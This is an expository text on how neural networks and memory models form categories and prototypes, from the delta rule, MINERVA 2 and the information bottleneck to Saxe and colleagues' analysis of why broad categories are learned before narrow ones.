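Suppose that such a network stores the visual patterns of the 50 dogs by adding up products of activations. It is then given a new dog whose pattern differs from the prototype in three elements. For a unit at one of those elements, 13 of the other 15 units match the prototype and 2 do not, a difference of 11. Each stored dog adds 0.36 × 11, or about 4, to the unit's input in the prototype's direction, so together they add about 200. Chance variation is only about 40, so the unit almost certainly switches to the prototype's value. The elements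 that already match the prototype stay the same for the same reason. A single round of updates usually turns the new dog's pattern into the prototype, and further rounds don't change it.

A memory that only adds up products also soon loses the individual dogs it has stored. A dog's own trace adds 15 in favor of keeping one of its flipped elements, but four other dogs, each adding about 4 against it, are enough to outweigh that.

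The delta rule preserves individual examples better. McClelland and Rumelhart trained a module on two recurring dogs, named *Rover* and *Fido*, and a stream of new dogs all called *dog*. Rover's appearance differed from the prototype in only one element. After 50 rounds of training, each of the three names retrieved its own visual pattern. The rule had built strong weights from Rover's one unusual element to the name units that distinguish *Rover* from *dog*.

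### What a weighted sum cannot learn

The delta rule can learn a set of patterns perfectly only if they meet a condition that McClelland and Rumelhart call linear predictability. Across the whole set, each unit's external input must be predictable from a weighted sum of the other units' activations.

Suppose that animals are large or small and black or white, and that only the large black ones and the small white ones bark. If the four kinds are equally common, neither size nor color alone predicts barking. A weighted sum of the two does not help, whatever the weights, because barking depends on their combination. Adding a unit for "large and black or small and white" would solve the problem, but in this model the programmer has to supply it.

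People do not seem to share this limitation. McClelland and Rumelhart discuss an experiment by Medin and Schwanenflugel in which people learned categories that no weighted sum of the separate features could divide, and in one case found them easier than categories that a weighted sum could divide. The two modelers replied that the outcome depends on how the stimuli are coded and that any model needs codes sensitive to combinations of features. This is a fair answer, but they admitted that the choice of such codes was still rather ad hoc, which weakens the claim that the structure emerges by itself. Hidden units trained by back-propagation can learn useful combinations on their own.

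### Storing only the examples

Hintzman's model, MINERVA 2, has no summary in storage at all. Every experience leaves a separate trace, a list of features with values of +1, −1 or 0. When a new pattern arrives as a cue, the model compares it with every trace. It adds up the products of the features and divides by the number of features that are nonzero in either pattern. This similarity, cubed, gives the activation of the trace:

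*Aᵢ* = *Sᵢ*³

The model then multiplies each trace by its activation and recalls the sum of the results. Because activation is the cube of similarity, close matches influence the sum far more than distant ones. A trace with a similarity of 0.8 has an activation of 0.512, which is 64 times the 0.008 of a trace with a similarity of 0.2.

Hintzman stored 3 examples of one category, 6 of another and 9 of a third in a model, making each example by flipping the sign of 4 of the 13 visual features of its category's prototype. He then gave the model only the category names. The recalled patterns were closer to the prototypes when the category had more examples, with average correlations of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.79. In one trial with nine examples, the recalled pattern had only one feature with the wrong sign, although every stored example had four.

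MINERVA 2 also reproduces the effect of delay. Hintzman erased features from the traces at random, each with a probability of 0.75, and accuracy fell more for the stored examples than for the prototypes. A stored example has one trace that matches it exactly, and it loses much of its advantage when that trace decays. The prototype moderately resembles many traces, so losing features from any one of them matters less. A slower decline for the prototype therefore need not mean that memory contains a separate summary.

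The recalled pattern is often a noisy mixture, but the model can clean it up by using it as the next cue. Three or four rounds of this usually produced an almost perfect copy of one of the stored names, though occasionally the wrong one.

The two theories are closer than they look. If a memory measures similarity by the sum of products and does not cube it, then for stored examples **f**₁ to **f***ₙ* and a cue **y**,

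(**f**₁ + … + **f***ₙ*) · **y** = **f**₁ · **y** + … + **f***ₙ* · **y**

The left side describes a memory that adds up the examples as it stores them, as a network does in its weights. The right side describes one that keeps them separate and adds up their responses at recall. The results are identical, so no test of the responses could distinguish the two. Cubing breaks the equality, and Hintzman regarded this as an advantage of separate traces, because the weight given to close matches can be set at recall. McClelland and Rumelhart favored a shared store partly because it can take less storage. A module of 24 units has 552 weights regardless of how many dogs it is shown, while storing 50 dogs as separate traces of 24 features would take 1,200 numbers.

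A programmer can look up how a particular network stores its memories, so the dispute is mainly about people. But the equation also implies that a network can respond more strongly to an unseen prototype than to its training examples without having a separate representation of the prototype.

### Few examples or many

Since both theories can produce prototype effects, a more useful comparison is when such effects appear. Knapp and Anderson (1983), in *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage*, answered this for a network that links every example of a category to the same response. They wrote each example as the prototype **p** plus a deviation **d***ᵢ*, so the sum of *n* examples is

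*n***p** + (**d**₁ + … + **d***ₙ*)

The prototype part grows in proportion to *n*, the number of examples. Random deviations from the prototype partly cancel, so their sum grows more slowly. With only a few examples, the deviations still matter, and the network responds best to the examples it has already seen.

The table below shows how quickly this changes in the dog simulation. It gives the sum of the average correlations between a test pattern and all the stored dogs.

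| Dogs stored | Prototype | Stored dog | New dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 2.80 | 2.16 |
| 24 | 14.40 | 9.28 | 8.64 |

The prototype overtakes the stored dogs when the third dog is added. A stored dog always scores 0.64 higher than a new one, but that difference matters less as the totals grow. In general, if *m* is the average correlation between an example and the prototype, the prototype overtakes the stored examples once their number exceeds 1 + 1/*m*. With heavier distortion and an *m* of 0.2, this takes more than six examples.

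Knapp and Anderson had people study dot patterns from three categories, which had 1, 6 and 24 different examples. They showed each category 24 times in total, so the categories differed only in the variety of their examples. They had usable data from 15 of the 21 participants. As the number of examples rose, accuracy fell for the studied patterns and rose for new patterns and for the prototypes, which had an advantage in the category with 24 examples. Participants put 63 percent of unrelated patterns into that category and 6 percent into the category with one example. Hintzman found a similar tendency in MINERVA 2 and explained that a random pattern is more likely to resemble at least one example by chance when a category has many.

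The distance between examples also matters. Knapp and Anderson represented each dot as a peak of activity that fades with distance. If four examples place a dot at equal distances around the prototype's dot, the added peaks are highest in the middle only when that distance is less than 0.69 of the distance over which a peak falls to 37 percent of its height. Beyond that, the four separate peaks stand out. The model therefore predicts no prototype effect when the examples are too far apart, which fits earlier experiments with larger distortions, where people did better on the studied patterns. Knapp and Anderson acknowledged, however, that models that store only prototypes or only examples could also explain their main results.

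McClelland and Rumelhart found the same dependence on number and distance when they simulated experiments by Bruce Whittlesea, who had trained people on distorted versions of five-letter strings. The scores below show how much stronger the module's response to each kind of string became with training.

| Training strings | Prototype | Trained strings |
|---|---|---|
| 5, with one letter changed | 0.28 | 0.24 |
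| 5, with two letters changed | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 15, with two letters changed | 0.25 | 0.18 |

With two letters changed, the trained strings still came out ahead of the prototype when there were five of them, although simple addition would have favored the prototype by then. This is probably because the delta rule keeps correcting the errors on each repeated string. The support from human data is uneven. Whittlesea did not run the condition in the first row, and in the condition with 15 strings, he found only a tiny advantage for strings closer to the prototype.

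### How the balance shifts during training

The balance between prototypes and examples also changes as a network learns. In *Development of Prototype Abstraction and Exemplar Memorization*, Baetu and Shultz (2010) trained 600 networks without category labels to reproduce patterns of ten binary features. The networks added hidden units as they learned. Each network received 15 examples from each of four categories and trained for between 5 and 700 passes through them.

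Baetu and Shultz measured a prototype effect as the extra error on examples far from their prototype compared with those close to it, and an exemplar effect as the extra error on new examples compared with trained ones. The exemplar effect grew throughout training. When the categories were well separated, the prototype effect on trained examples shrank, because the networks eventually reproduced even the unusual ones accurately. The prototype effect grew on new examples, which the networks could not have memorized. A network can therefore seem to be losing its prototypes or sharpening them, depending on whether it is tested on trained or new examples.

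When the categories overlapped heavily, the prototype effect reversed and the networks made larger errors on examples close to the prototype. Baetu and Shultz attributed this to confusion between very similar examples, and noted that people had shown a similar reversal with poorly separated categories. Another possible cause is that the far examples resembled one another more than the close ones did. In this condition, the close examples had 4 of their 10 features flipped and the far ones had 8. Four flips leave a correlation with the prototype of 0.2, but eight give −0.6, so the far examples cluster around the prototype's opposite, the pattern with all 10 features flipped.

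## Why does compressing data produce categories?

McClelland and Rumelhart's module had to represent dogs, cats and bagels with a single set of weights. Sharing weights like this is one kind of bottleneck, a limit that forces a network to describe its inputs with less information than they contain. Such a network does best when it drops the details whose loss adds least to its error, and these are often the details that distinguish similar things. If the table of facts is small enough, we can calculate exactly which details the network will drop using ordinary arithmetic.

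### Four items and two hidden units

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates its mathematics with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The table below is a version of their example with seven features.

| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
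| roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network has one input unit for each item and one output unit for each feature, with a hidden layer between them. The network is linear, so each unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, and it has no biases. When the canary's input unit is on, the seven outputs should match the canary's column.

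Singular value decomposition splits the table into modes, which are patterns of items and features that vary together. Each mode has a strength, called its singular value, and adding up all the modes restores the table.

| Mode | Features involved | Singular value | Squared error left after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four items | all seven, *grow* most | √7 | 5 |
| animals against plants | *move*, *fly*, *swim* against *roots*, *bark*, *petals* | √3 | 2 |
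| canary against salmon | *fly* against *swim* | 1 | 1 |
| oak against rose | *bark* against *petals* | 1 | 0 |

A network that outputs only zeros has a squared error of 12, one for each 1 in the table. Adding a mode reduces this error by the square of the mode's singular value, so the first mode reduces it by 7 and the second by 3.

A linear network can represent only as many modes as it has hidden units, and its error is lowest when it represents the strongest ones. With one hidden unit, it gives every item the same output, the average of all four items' outputs: 1 for *grow*, 0.5 for *move* and *roots*, and 0.25 for each of the rest.

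With two hidden units, the network can also separate animals from plants. But only the third mode distinguishes the canary from the salmon, and two units can't represent three modes. Once training has reduced the error as far as two units allow, the network therefore gives both animals the same output. As with Elman's next-word predictions, the squared error is smallest at the average, so the output for *fly*, which should be 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon, is 0.5 for both. The full output for either animal is 1 for *grow* and *move*, 0.5 for *fly* and *swim*, and 0 for everything else. The remaining squared error of 2 comes from eight entries that are each off by 0.5.

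One limit has thus produced both a category and its prototype, an animal that half flies and half swims and matches neither example. The two animals also have identical hidden patterns, because with two hidden units carrying two modes, any difference between the patterns would change the output. For instance, one unit could be at 1 for every item while the other is at +1 for animals and −1 for plants.

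With a third hidden unit, the network can reach the same error of 1 by separating the canary from the salmon, separating the oak from the rose, or partially separating both pairs, because the last two modes are equally strong. The random starting weights determine which it does, so two networks trained on this table could end up with different categories.

The argument is exact only for linear networks. Two hidden units with an S-shaped activation function can produce four clearly different patterns, such as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and output units with biases could then reproduce the whole table. The canary and the salmon still could not have opposite patterns like (0, 0) and (1, 1), because no weighted sum could then separate the animals from the plants, which is the same problem the delta rule had with barking. They would therefore have to differ in only one unit, so some of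 the similarity survives.

### Autoencoders and principal components

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a hidden layer. If a linear autoencoder with two hidden units is trained on the four items, with each item's values for the seven features as both input and target, it keeps the same two modes and produces the same averages as the network above. That network had a separate input unit for each item, so all the similarity came from the targets, whereas the autoencoder's inputs already overlap because the canary and the salmon share two of their three features.

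Principal component analysis, a closely related calculation, finds the directions in which data vary most. It usually begins by subtracting each feature's average. In this table, that removes the mode shared by all four items, so the first principal component separates animals from plants. A linear autoencoder with *k* hidden units, trained on data centered this way, does best when its hidden layer captures the first *k* components, though each hidden unit may carry a mixture of them.

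The compressed network also fills in missing features. If we give the two-unit autoencoder an input in which only *fly* is 1, its strongest output is *move*, at 0.24. *Fly* and *swim* are both 0.12, while *roots* is slightly negative. The output correctly indicates that a flying thing moves, but it no longer distinguishes flying from swimming. Both happen because the network gives the two animals a single description.

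### Keeping only what predicts

A network that predicts the next word can discard more of its input than an autoencoder can, because it only has to keep what helps predict that word, while an autoencoder has to keep enough to reconstruct the whole input.

In a simple example, the words *man*, *woman*, *book* and *rock* are equally common, so it takes 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions, to identify one of them. *Eat* and *think* each follow *man* half the time, and the same is true of *woman*. *Move* always follows *book* and *rock*. Without knowing the current word, the uncertainty about the next one is 1.5 bits, because *move* has a probability of 1/2 and the other two verbs have 1/4 each. Knowing the current word reduces this to 1 bit after *man* or *woman* and to 0 after *book* or *rock*, an average of 0.5 bits. The current word therefore provides 1 bit of information about the next.

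If a network merges *man* with *woman* and *book* with *rock*, its description of each word shrinks from 2 bits to 1, which records only the pair the word belongs to. The network still has the full 1 bit of information about what comes next, because the discarded bit was useless for predicting it.

In 1999, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek turned this trade-off into a general method, the information bottleneck. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, give its objective as

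minimize *I*(*X*; *T*) − β *I*(*T*; *Y*)

Here *X* is the input, *T* is the compressed description and *Y* is what the network has to predict. *I* stands for mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. The constant β sets how many extra bits of description are acceptable for each extra bit of information about *Y*.

| Description | *I*(*X*; *T*) | *I*(*T*; *Y*) | Objective |
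|---|---|---|---|
| four separate words | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| *man* with *woman*, *book* with *rock* | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| *man* with *book*, *woman* with *rock* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| all four together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping the words into sensible pairs gives the lowest score when β is above 1, and lumping them all together does when β is below 1. Keeping the four words separate never gives the lowest score. The mismatched pairs compress the words just as much as the sensible pairs but are useless for prediction, so only the need to predict favors the sensible pairs.

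Real words are rarely perfect substitutes. Suppose that *eat* follows *man* 60 percent of the time and *woman* 40 percent of the time, and that *think* follows them otherwise. Merging the two words still shortens the description by half a bit on average, but it now loses about 0.015 bits of predictive information. If each word must belong to exactly one group, the method separates them only when β exceeds about 34. It therefore produces coarse categories when β is low and finer ones as β rises.

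It also allows partial membership. In the best solution, the probability of assigning input *x* to group *t* is

*p*(*t* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*t*) · 2^(−β*D*)

where *D* is the number of extra bits needed, on average, to encode what follows *x* when using the group's prediction instead of the prediction for *x* itself. An input that fits the group's prediction poorly belongs to it less, which amounts to a measure of typicality. The group's own prediction is the average of its members' predictions, weighted by how much each belongs. For *man* and *woman*, that average is an even split between *eat* and *think*, which is true of neither word.

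The same trade-off appears in human vocabularies. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes work by Noga Zaslavsky and others that applied the method to color words. A speaker has one of 330 color chips in mind, with some uncertainty between similar shades, and a listener must identify the chip from the word. Possible vocabularies range from a single word for all colors, which would be simple but useless, to a separate word for each chip, which would be precise but unwieldy. Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, gained more and finer color terms over 40 years and stayed close to the best available trade-off throughout.

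This is evidence that efficient systems exist and last, though it does not prove that a pressure for efficiency created them. As Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out, the complexity measure also does not account for the shape of categories. A word for one compact region of colors and a word for scattered patches count as equally complex if people use them equally often, just as the mismatched pairs in the table take the same 1 bit.

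### Why predicting text is the same as shortening it

Compression usually means making a file smaller, and next-word prediction does this too. An ideal code uses −log₂ *q* bits for a word that a model gives probability *q*. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 takes 2, and one with a probability of 1 takes none. The sender and the receiver run the same model, so the receiver can work out which word each stretch of code stands for.

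Developers train a language model by minimizing the average of −log *q* over the words that come next. This average is the length of the code per word, apart from the choice of units, so each improvement in prediction shortens the code by the same amount. In the four-word example, a model that knows only how common each verb is needs 1.5 bits per verb, while one that also uses the preceding noun needs 0.5. The difference of 1 bit is the information the noun gives about the verb.

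A model can save that bit without forming any categories, however. If it stores separate probabilities for each of the four nouns, its code is exactly as short as the code of a model that merges them. Merging gives a shorter total only when we also count the description of the model itself, which then needs two lists of probabilities instead of four. Ordinary training does not count the length of this description. Merging can also help with new text, because evidence about *man* then improves the predictions for *woman*, but it does not help a network on examples it has already memorized.

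The code for the text is lossless compression, because the receiver recovers every word, but the hidden patterns can be lossy, meaning that they permanently discard details of the input. Lossy compression is what groups inputs together, and better prediction leads to it only when something limits the network.

### When hidden units are scarce

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, tested such a limit on Elman's simple recurrent network. They generated strings of letters from a small grammar, which consists of numbered nodes connected by arrows, each labeled with a letter. Moving from node to node along the arrows and writing down their letters produces a string. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows, so what may come next depends on the current node and can't be determined from the current letter alone.

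A network with only three hidden units was trained on 60,000 strings to predict each next letter. A string counted as accepted if the network had given every letter in it an activation above 0.3. In one test, the network accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings. In another, with 130,000 random strings, it accepted the 260 that happened to be grammatical and rejected the rest.

The researchers clustered the hidden patterns and found groups that matched the nodes of the grammar. Patterns that led to the same predictions were grouped together even when the current letters differed. Within each group, the patterns still varied slightly depending on the letters that had led to that node.

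A network with 15 hidden units made equally good judgments, but its clusters were less tidy. Only two of the nodes had a single cluster each. The patterns for three others split by the preceding arrow, although that information was useless for prediction. The network had enough units to keep this difference without predicting worse, so training did not remove it. Good performance on a task is therefore poor evidence that a network has the categories a person would use to describe the task.

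Having few units can also make a network merge states that it needs to keep separate. Two of the nodes allow the same next letters, *X* or *S*, but differ in which letters can come after those. Some of the three-unit networks gave these nodes nearly identical patterns, so they could not distinguish the first *X* in a string from the second. They still predicted the next letter correctly, but made errors on the letter after it.

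In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also compared hidden patterns before and after training, a control missing from Elman's study, using a smaller grammar. Before training, the patterns already clustered by letter, the effect Kolen pointed to. After 100 passes through the strings, they clustered by which letters the network predicted next. For example, the patterns for *P*, *S* and the start signal came together because *X* or *S* can follow all three. Some clustering therefore existed before training, but learning determined which letters were grouped together.

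### What limits a wide network

Modern networks often have no layer as narrow as this. Elman's network already had 150 hidden units for 29 words. With four hidden units, the linear network for the four living things could reproduce the whole table and keep every item separate. Without a narrow layer, some other limit has to force the network to compress.

One candidate is weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small. Suppose that the linear network has plenty of hidden units and that training minimizes half the squared error plus *c*/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Building a mode of strength *a* then costs at least *ca*. If the mode has strength *s* in the table, its total contribution is

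½(*s* − *a*)² + *ca*

This is smallest when *a* = *s* − *c*, or when *a* = 0 if *c* is larger than *s*. With *c* = 1, the first two modes shrink to strengths of 1.65 and 0.73, and the last two disappear. The network again gives the canary and the salmon the same output, although the layer is wide enough to separate them. The output is a weaker version of the prototype, with 0.62 for *grow*, 0.52 for *move*, and 0.26 for both *fly* and *swim*.

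Noise in the hidden activations is another limit, because the next layer cannot reliably distinguish patterns that are closer together than the size of the noise. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, adds this kind of noise. Training time is also a limit, since a network may have learned only the strongest modes if training stops early.

For a language model, the amount of data may be the most important limit. A hidden layer may have thousands of units, and it can be wide compared with the vocabulary but still narrow compared with the enormous number of different passages the model has to respond to. Many of these passages occur only once in the training text. The model cannot learn a separate prediction for each possible passage, so it has to reuse what it learned from one to handle others.

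### The dispute over compression during training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that ordinary training compresses the input even when nothing is designed to limit how much information the network keeps. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes, and tracked how much information each layer held about the input and about the label. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more.

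The researchers attributed this compression to the randomness of training. Each update uses only a sample of the data, so the weight changes vary from step to step. Once the error is low, this variation dominates, and the weights drift at random among settings that work equally well. The researchers argued that the drift erases irrelevant details and that this largely explains why deep networks handle new examples well. In their own experiments, however, compression also removed useful information about the label when they trained on only 5 percent of the patterns.

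*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019; updated from a 2018 conference paper) traced the effect mainly to how Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had measured information. A network without noise usually gives different inputs at least slightly different activations, so in principle it loses no information. To get a useful number, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had divided the range of each activation, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as the same.

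For example, a single hidden unit might receive one of four equally likely inputs (−2, −1, 1 or 2), multiply it by a weight, and apply the S-shaped function tanh, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used.

| Weight | Activations for inputs 1 and 2 | Bins used by all four inputs | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 0.46, 0.76 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 5 | 0.9999, 1.0000 | 2 | 1 bit |

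As the weight grows during training, the measured information rises and then falls, even though the four activations remain different numbers. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. Compression still appeared in tanh networks trained on all the data at once, so random sampling was not the main cause. They also found that networks could do well on new examples without compressing.

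When some parts of the input were irrelevant to the task, the network's hidden layers lost information about those parts. This happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterward.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) added noise to networks so that the information in their layers was finite, and traced the loss of information during training to inputs of the same class moving closer together. Networks without noise formed such clusters too. The binned measurements were unreliable as a count of lost bits, but they had been tracking this clustering, which bears directly on categories.

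Later results still depend on the network and the method. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites an experiment in which ReLU networks showed no compression phase and a 2023 analysis that found one in a large image classifier. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the binning problem by training 375 networks whose hidden units could only be 0 or 1. This makes the information in a layer finite, but 10,000 test images are only enough to measure it reliably in layers of up to about ten units.

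Most of their networks lost at least a quarter of their peak information by the end of training, and weight decay could increase the loss. In one network trained on handwritten digits, a layer ended with slightly more than 3.32 bits, the amount needed to distinguish ten equally likely patterns. This suggests that nearly all the images had collapsed into ten patterns, one for each digit. Across the tasks, however, more compression did not consistently coincide with better results on new images.

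A layer can also lose information about its input without forming clusters. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) point out that a layer can carry little information about its input either because the members of each class lie close together or because noise obscures their differences. Across about 500 trained models, they found no reliable link between the amount of information and how tightly the classes clustered. Some training settings reversed the expected relationship.

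### Language models as lossy compression

In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), Conklin, Hosking and colleagues looked for the two phases in large language models. They used OLMo2, a family of models with public copies saved at intervals during training. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through these copies and estimated how much information the hidden patterns contained about the input tokens (words or pieces of words) and about the tokens that followed. In the 7-billion-weight model, information about the following tokens rose first. Then, as the prediction error leveled off, information about the input slowly fell. The 32-billion-weight model behaved similarly.

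To measure how efficiently each model compresses, they also divided the information it retains about what follows by the information it retains about the input. Across 47 models from several developers, this ratio correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. Information about what follows, by itself, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08), so the better models differed mainly in retaining less about individual input tokens.

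The estimates are rough. For most of the results, the researchers counted only the current token as the input, because longer passages repeat too rarely to give reliable statistics. But the hidden pattern also depends on earlier tokens, which can help predict the next one, so the line they treat as the limit of perfect efficiency is not a strict limit. Their method also assigns hidden patterns to random reference directions, a softer form of binning. If it shares the properties of the earlier bins, a fall in measured information would mean that the patterns for different tokens had become more similar. That would fit the formation of categories, but it would not show which tokens' patterns had become more alike.

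The smallest model's results are the hardest to explain by scarcity alone. This model, with 1 billion weights, completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from efficient compression. Its hidden patterns also reflected individual tokens more, and their context less, than those of the larger models. In the grammar experiment, by contrast, fewer hidden units had produced cleaner categories. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a language model may need a certain size before it can compress text this varied.

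## Why are broad categories learned before narrow ones?

A network with too few hidden units learns only the strongest modes of its data, while one with plenty can learn every mode but starts with the strongest. Partway through training, the larger network may therefore treat a canary and a salmon alike even though it has enough hidden units to distinguish them. Psychologists saw this learning order in simulations years before anyone could explain it mathematically.

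### Rumelhart's network of living things

In the early 1990s, David Rumelhart built a network that learned facts about eight living things: a pine, an oak, a rose, a daisy, a robin, a canary, a sunfish and a salmon. Each had its own input unit, so nothing in the inputs made the robin more like the canary than like the pine. Four more input units stood for the relations *is a*, *is*, *can* and *has*. Given *canary* and *can*, the network had to switch on the outputs for *grow*, *move*, *fly* and *sing*. Signals from the eight living-thing units passed through a shared hidden layer before combining with signals from the relation units, and the patterns of activity in that layer became the network's representations of the eight things.

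In their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*, Timothy Rogers and McClelland analyzed a version of this network and compared its hidden patterns at several points in training. According to Saxe and colleagues, the animals separated from the plants first, then the birds from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and finally the individual species from one another. This order is called progressive differentiation, and some psychologists had argued since the 1970s that children's concepts develop the same way.

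The outputs of Rumelhart's network for *is a* included category names such as *bird* and *animal*, which made the categories easier to learn. But these names are not necessary. A network trained on the table of four living things in the previous section, which contains no category names, also learns broad categories before narrow ones.

### Why strong modes grow first

Saxe and colleagues worked out the order exactly for the linear network with one hidden layer. For any one mode, such a network behaves like a chain of two numbers. The first, *c*, is how strongly the input weights pass the mode to the hidden layer, and the second, *d*, is how strongly the output weights pass it on. The mode's strength in the output is the product *a* = *cd*, and training should bring this to *s*, the mode's strength in the data. Gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

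τ d*c*/d*t* = *d*(*s* − *cd*)

τ d*d*/d*t* = *c*(*s* − *cd*)

where τ sets the unit of time and is longer when the learning steps are smaller. If *c* and *d* start out small and equal, their product follows

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

which has the solution

*a*(*t*) = *s* / (1 + (*s*/*a*₀ − 1) e^(−2*st*/τ))

with *a*₀ as the starting strength.

This curve is S-shaped because each number's rate of change is proportional to the other number. While both are tiny, they barely change. As one grows, it speeds up the other, and growth then slows as the mode approaches its full strength and little error remains. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this dynamical feedback and argue that it explains many features of how deep networks learn.

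The early growth works like compound interest at a rate of 2*s*, so a stronger mode doubles more often. If a mode starts at a small strength ε and counts as learned when it comes within ε of *s*, the time it needs is about

*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

The logarithm changes little from mode to mode, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. In the four-item table, the mode shared by all four items has a strength of √7, the mode separating animals from plants has √3, and the two modes that separate single species each have 1. Their relative learning times are therefore about 0.38, 0.58 and 1.

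A shallow network, with weights running directly from inputs to outputs, can represent the same table but learns it differently. With no second number to wait for, a mode's strength *b* follows τ d*b*/d*t* = *s* − *b*. Starting from zero, this gives

*b*(*t*) = *s*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

In the shallow network, every mode grows from the start and reaches half its final strength after 0.69τ, regardless of *s*. The network therefore learns to tell animals from plants at the same time as it learns to tell canaries from salmon.

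Rogers and McClelland note that theories of child development based on symbols tended to explain a sudden change in a child's abilities as the discovery of a new rule. The deep linear network's S-shaped learning curve shows that a long plateau can end in rapid improvement without any change in the learning procedure. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but barely change how long the rise takes.

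### How the salmon comes to fly

The network's output for an item and a feature is the sum of the modes' contributions. For the salmon and *fly*, the first mode contributes 0.25, because one of the four items flies. The second adds another 0.25, because flying is more common among the animals than among the plants. The third subtracts 0.5, because the canary flies and the salmon doesn't. If the network finished learning each mode before starting the next, its output for "salmon can fly" would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and then fall to 0.

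The table below follows the growth formula with a starting strength of 0.0001 for every mode and time measured in units of τ.

| Time | All four items | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon | Output for "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 6% | 1% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 100% | 65% | 4% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 23% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0.16 |
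| 6 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0.03 |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0.00 |

The stages overlap a little, so the output peaks at about 0.43 instead of 0.5. The hidden patterns separate in the same order. At time 3, the canary's pattern is 1.08 from the oak's but only 0.28 from the salmon's. By the end of training, these distances are 1.65 and 1.41.

No example showed the network a flying salmon. The mistake arises because gradient descent reduces the total error, which can increase the error on some entries. Completing the second mode lowers the total squared error from 5 to 2, but raises the squared error for this entry from 0.06 to 0.25. Saxe and colleagues compare such mistakes to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, which children could not have learned from direct experience. The comparison shows that a learner can acquire a false belief from true examples, but not that children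 acquire theirs this way.

A shallow network never makes this mistake. It has a separate weight from *salmon* to *fly*, which training on the canary does not change. If that weight starts at zero, it is already correct and stays at zero. In the deep network, the canary and the salmon share the weights that lead from the hidden layer to *fly*.

The same sharing determines how far a new fact spreads. Suppose the network learns that the canary has some new property, and only the weights from the hidden layer to the new output change. The output for any other item then depends on how similar its hidden pattern is to the canary's. If the network learns the fact at time 2 in the table, it extends the property to the salmon with a strength of 0.99 and to the oak with a strength of 0.88. At time 3, the values are 0.96 and 0.39, and after training they are 0.37 and 0.14. According to Saxe and colleagues,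 children's generalizations narrow in a similar way, with younger children extending a new property such as being warm-blooded to distantly related things and older children extending it only to close relatives.

### From four items to a family tree

Saxe and colleagues also generated data from a branching tree that imitates evolution, to show that the order does not depend on one particular table. Each feature starts at the root as +1 or −1 and has a small chance of switching sign along each branch. Species that separated recently therefore share more features.

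In a tree with eight species, two branches at every fork, and a 15 percent chance of a switch along each branch, the average correlation is 0.49 between two birds, 0.24 between a bird and a fish, and 0.12 between an animal and a plant. The square of each mode's strength is proportional to a species' total similarity to its own group, including itself, minus its total similarity to the neighboring group. This difference is about 1.5 for animals against plants, 1.0 for birds against fish, and 0.5 for one species against another. The relative learning times are 0.58, 0.71 and 1. Saxe and colleagues proved that the strengths always fall from the top of such a tree to the bottom, so a deep linear network always learns the broad distinctions first.

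### Typicality without a circular definition

Any attempt to define a category by its shared features risks going in a circle. To know which animals are birds, we need to know which features matter for birds, and to know which features matter, we need to know which animals are birds. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality and a category's prototype in terms of each other. Using the strengths from the table itself, their formulas for one mode are

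*vᵢ* = (1/*s*) Σ*ₘ* *uₘ oₘᵢ*

*uₘ* = (1/*s*) Σ*ᵢ* *vᵢ oₘᵢ*

Here *oₘᵢ* is the table's entry for feature *m* and item *i*, *vᵢ* is the item's typicality, and *uₘ* is the feature's weight in the prototype. An item is typical if it has the features with the largest weights in the prototype, and a feature has a large weight if the typical items have it.

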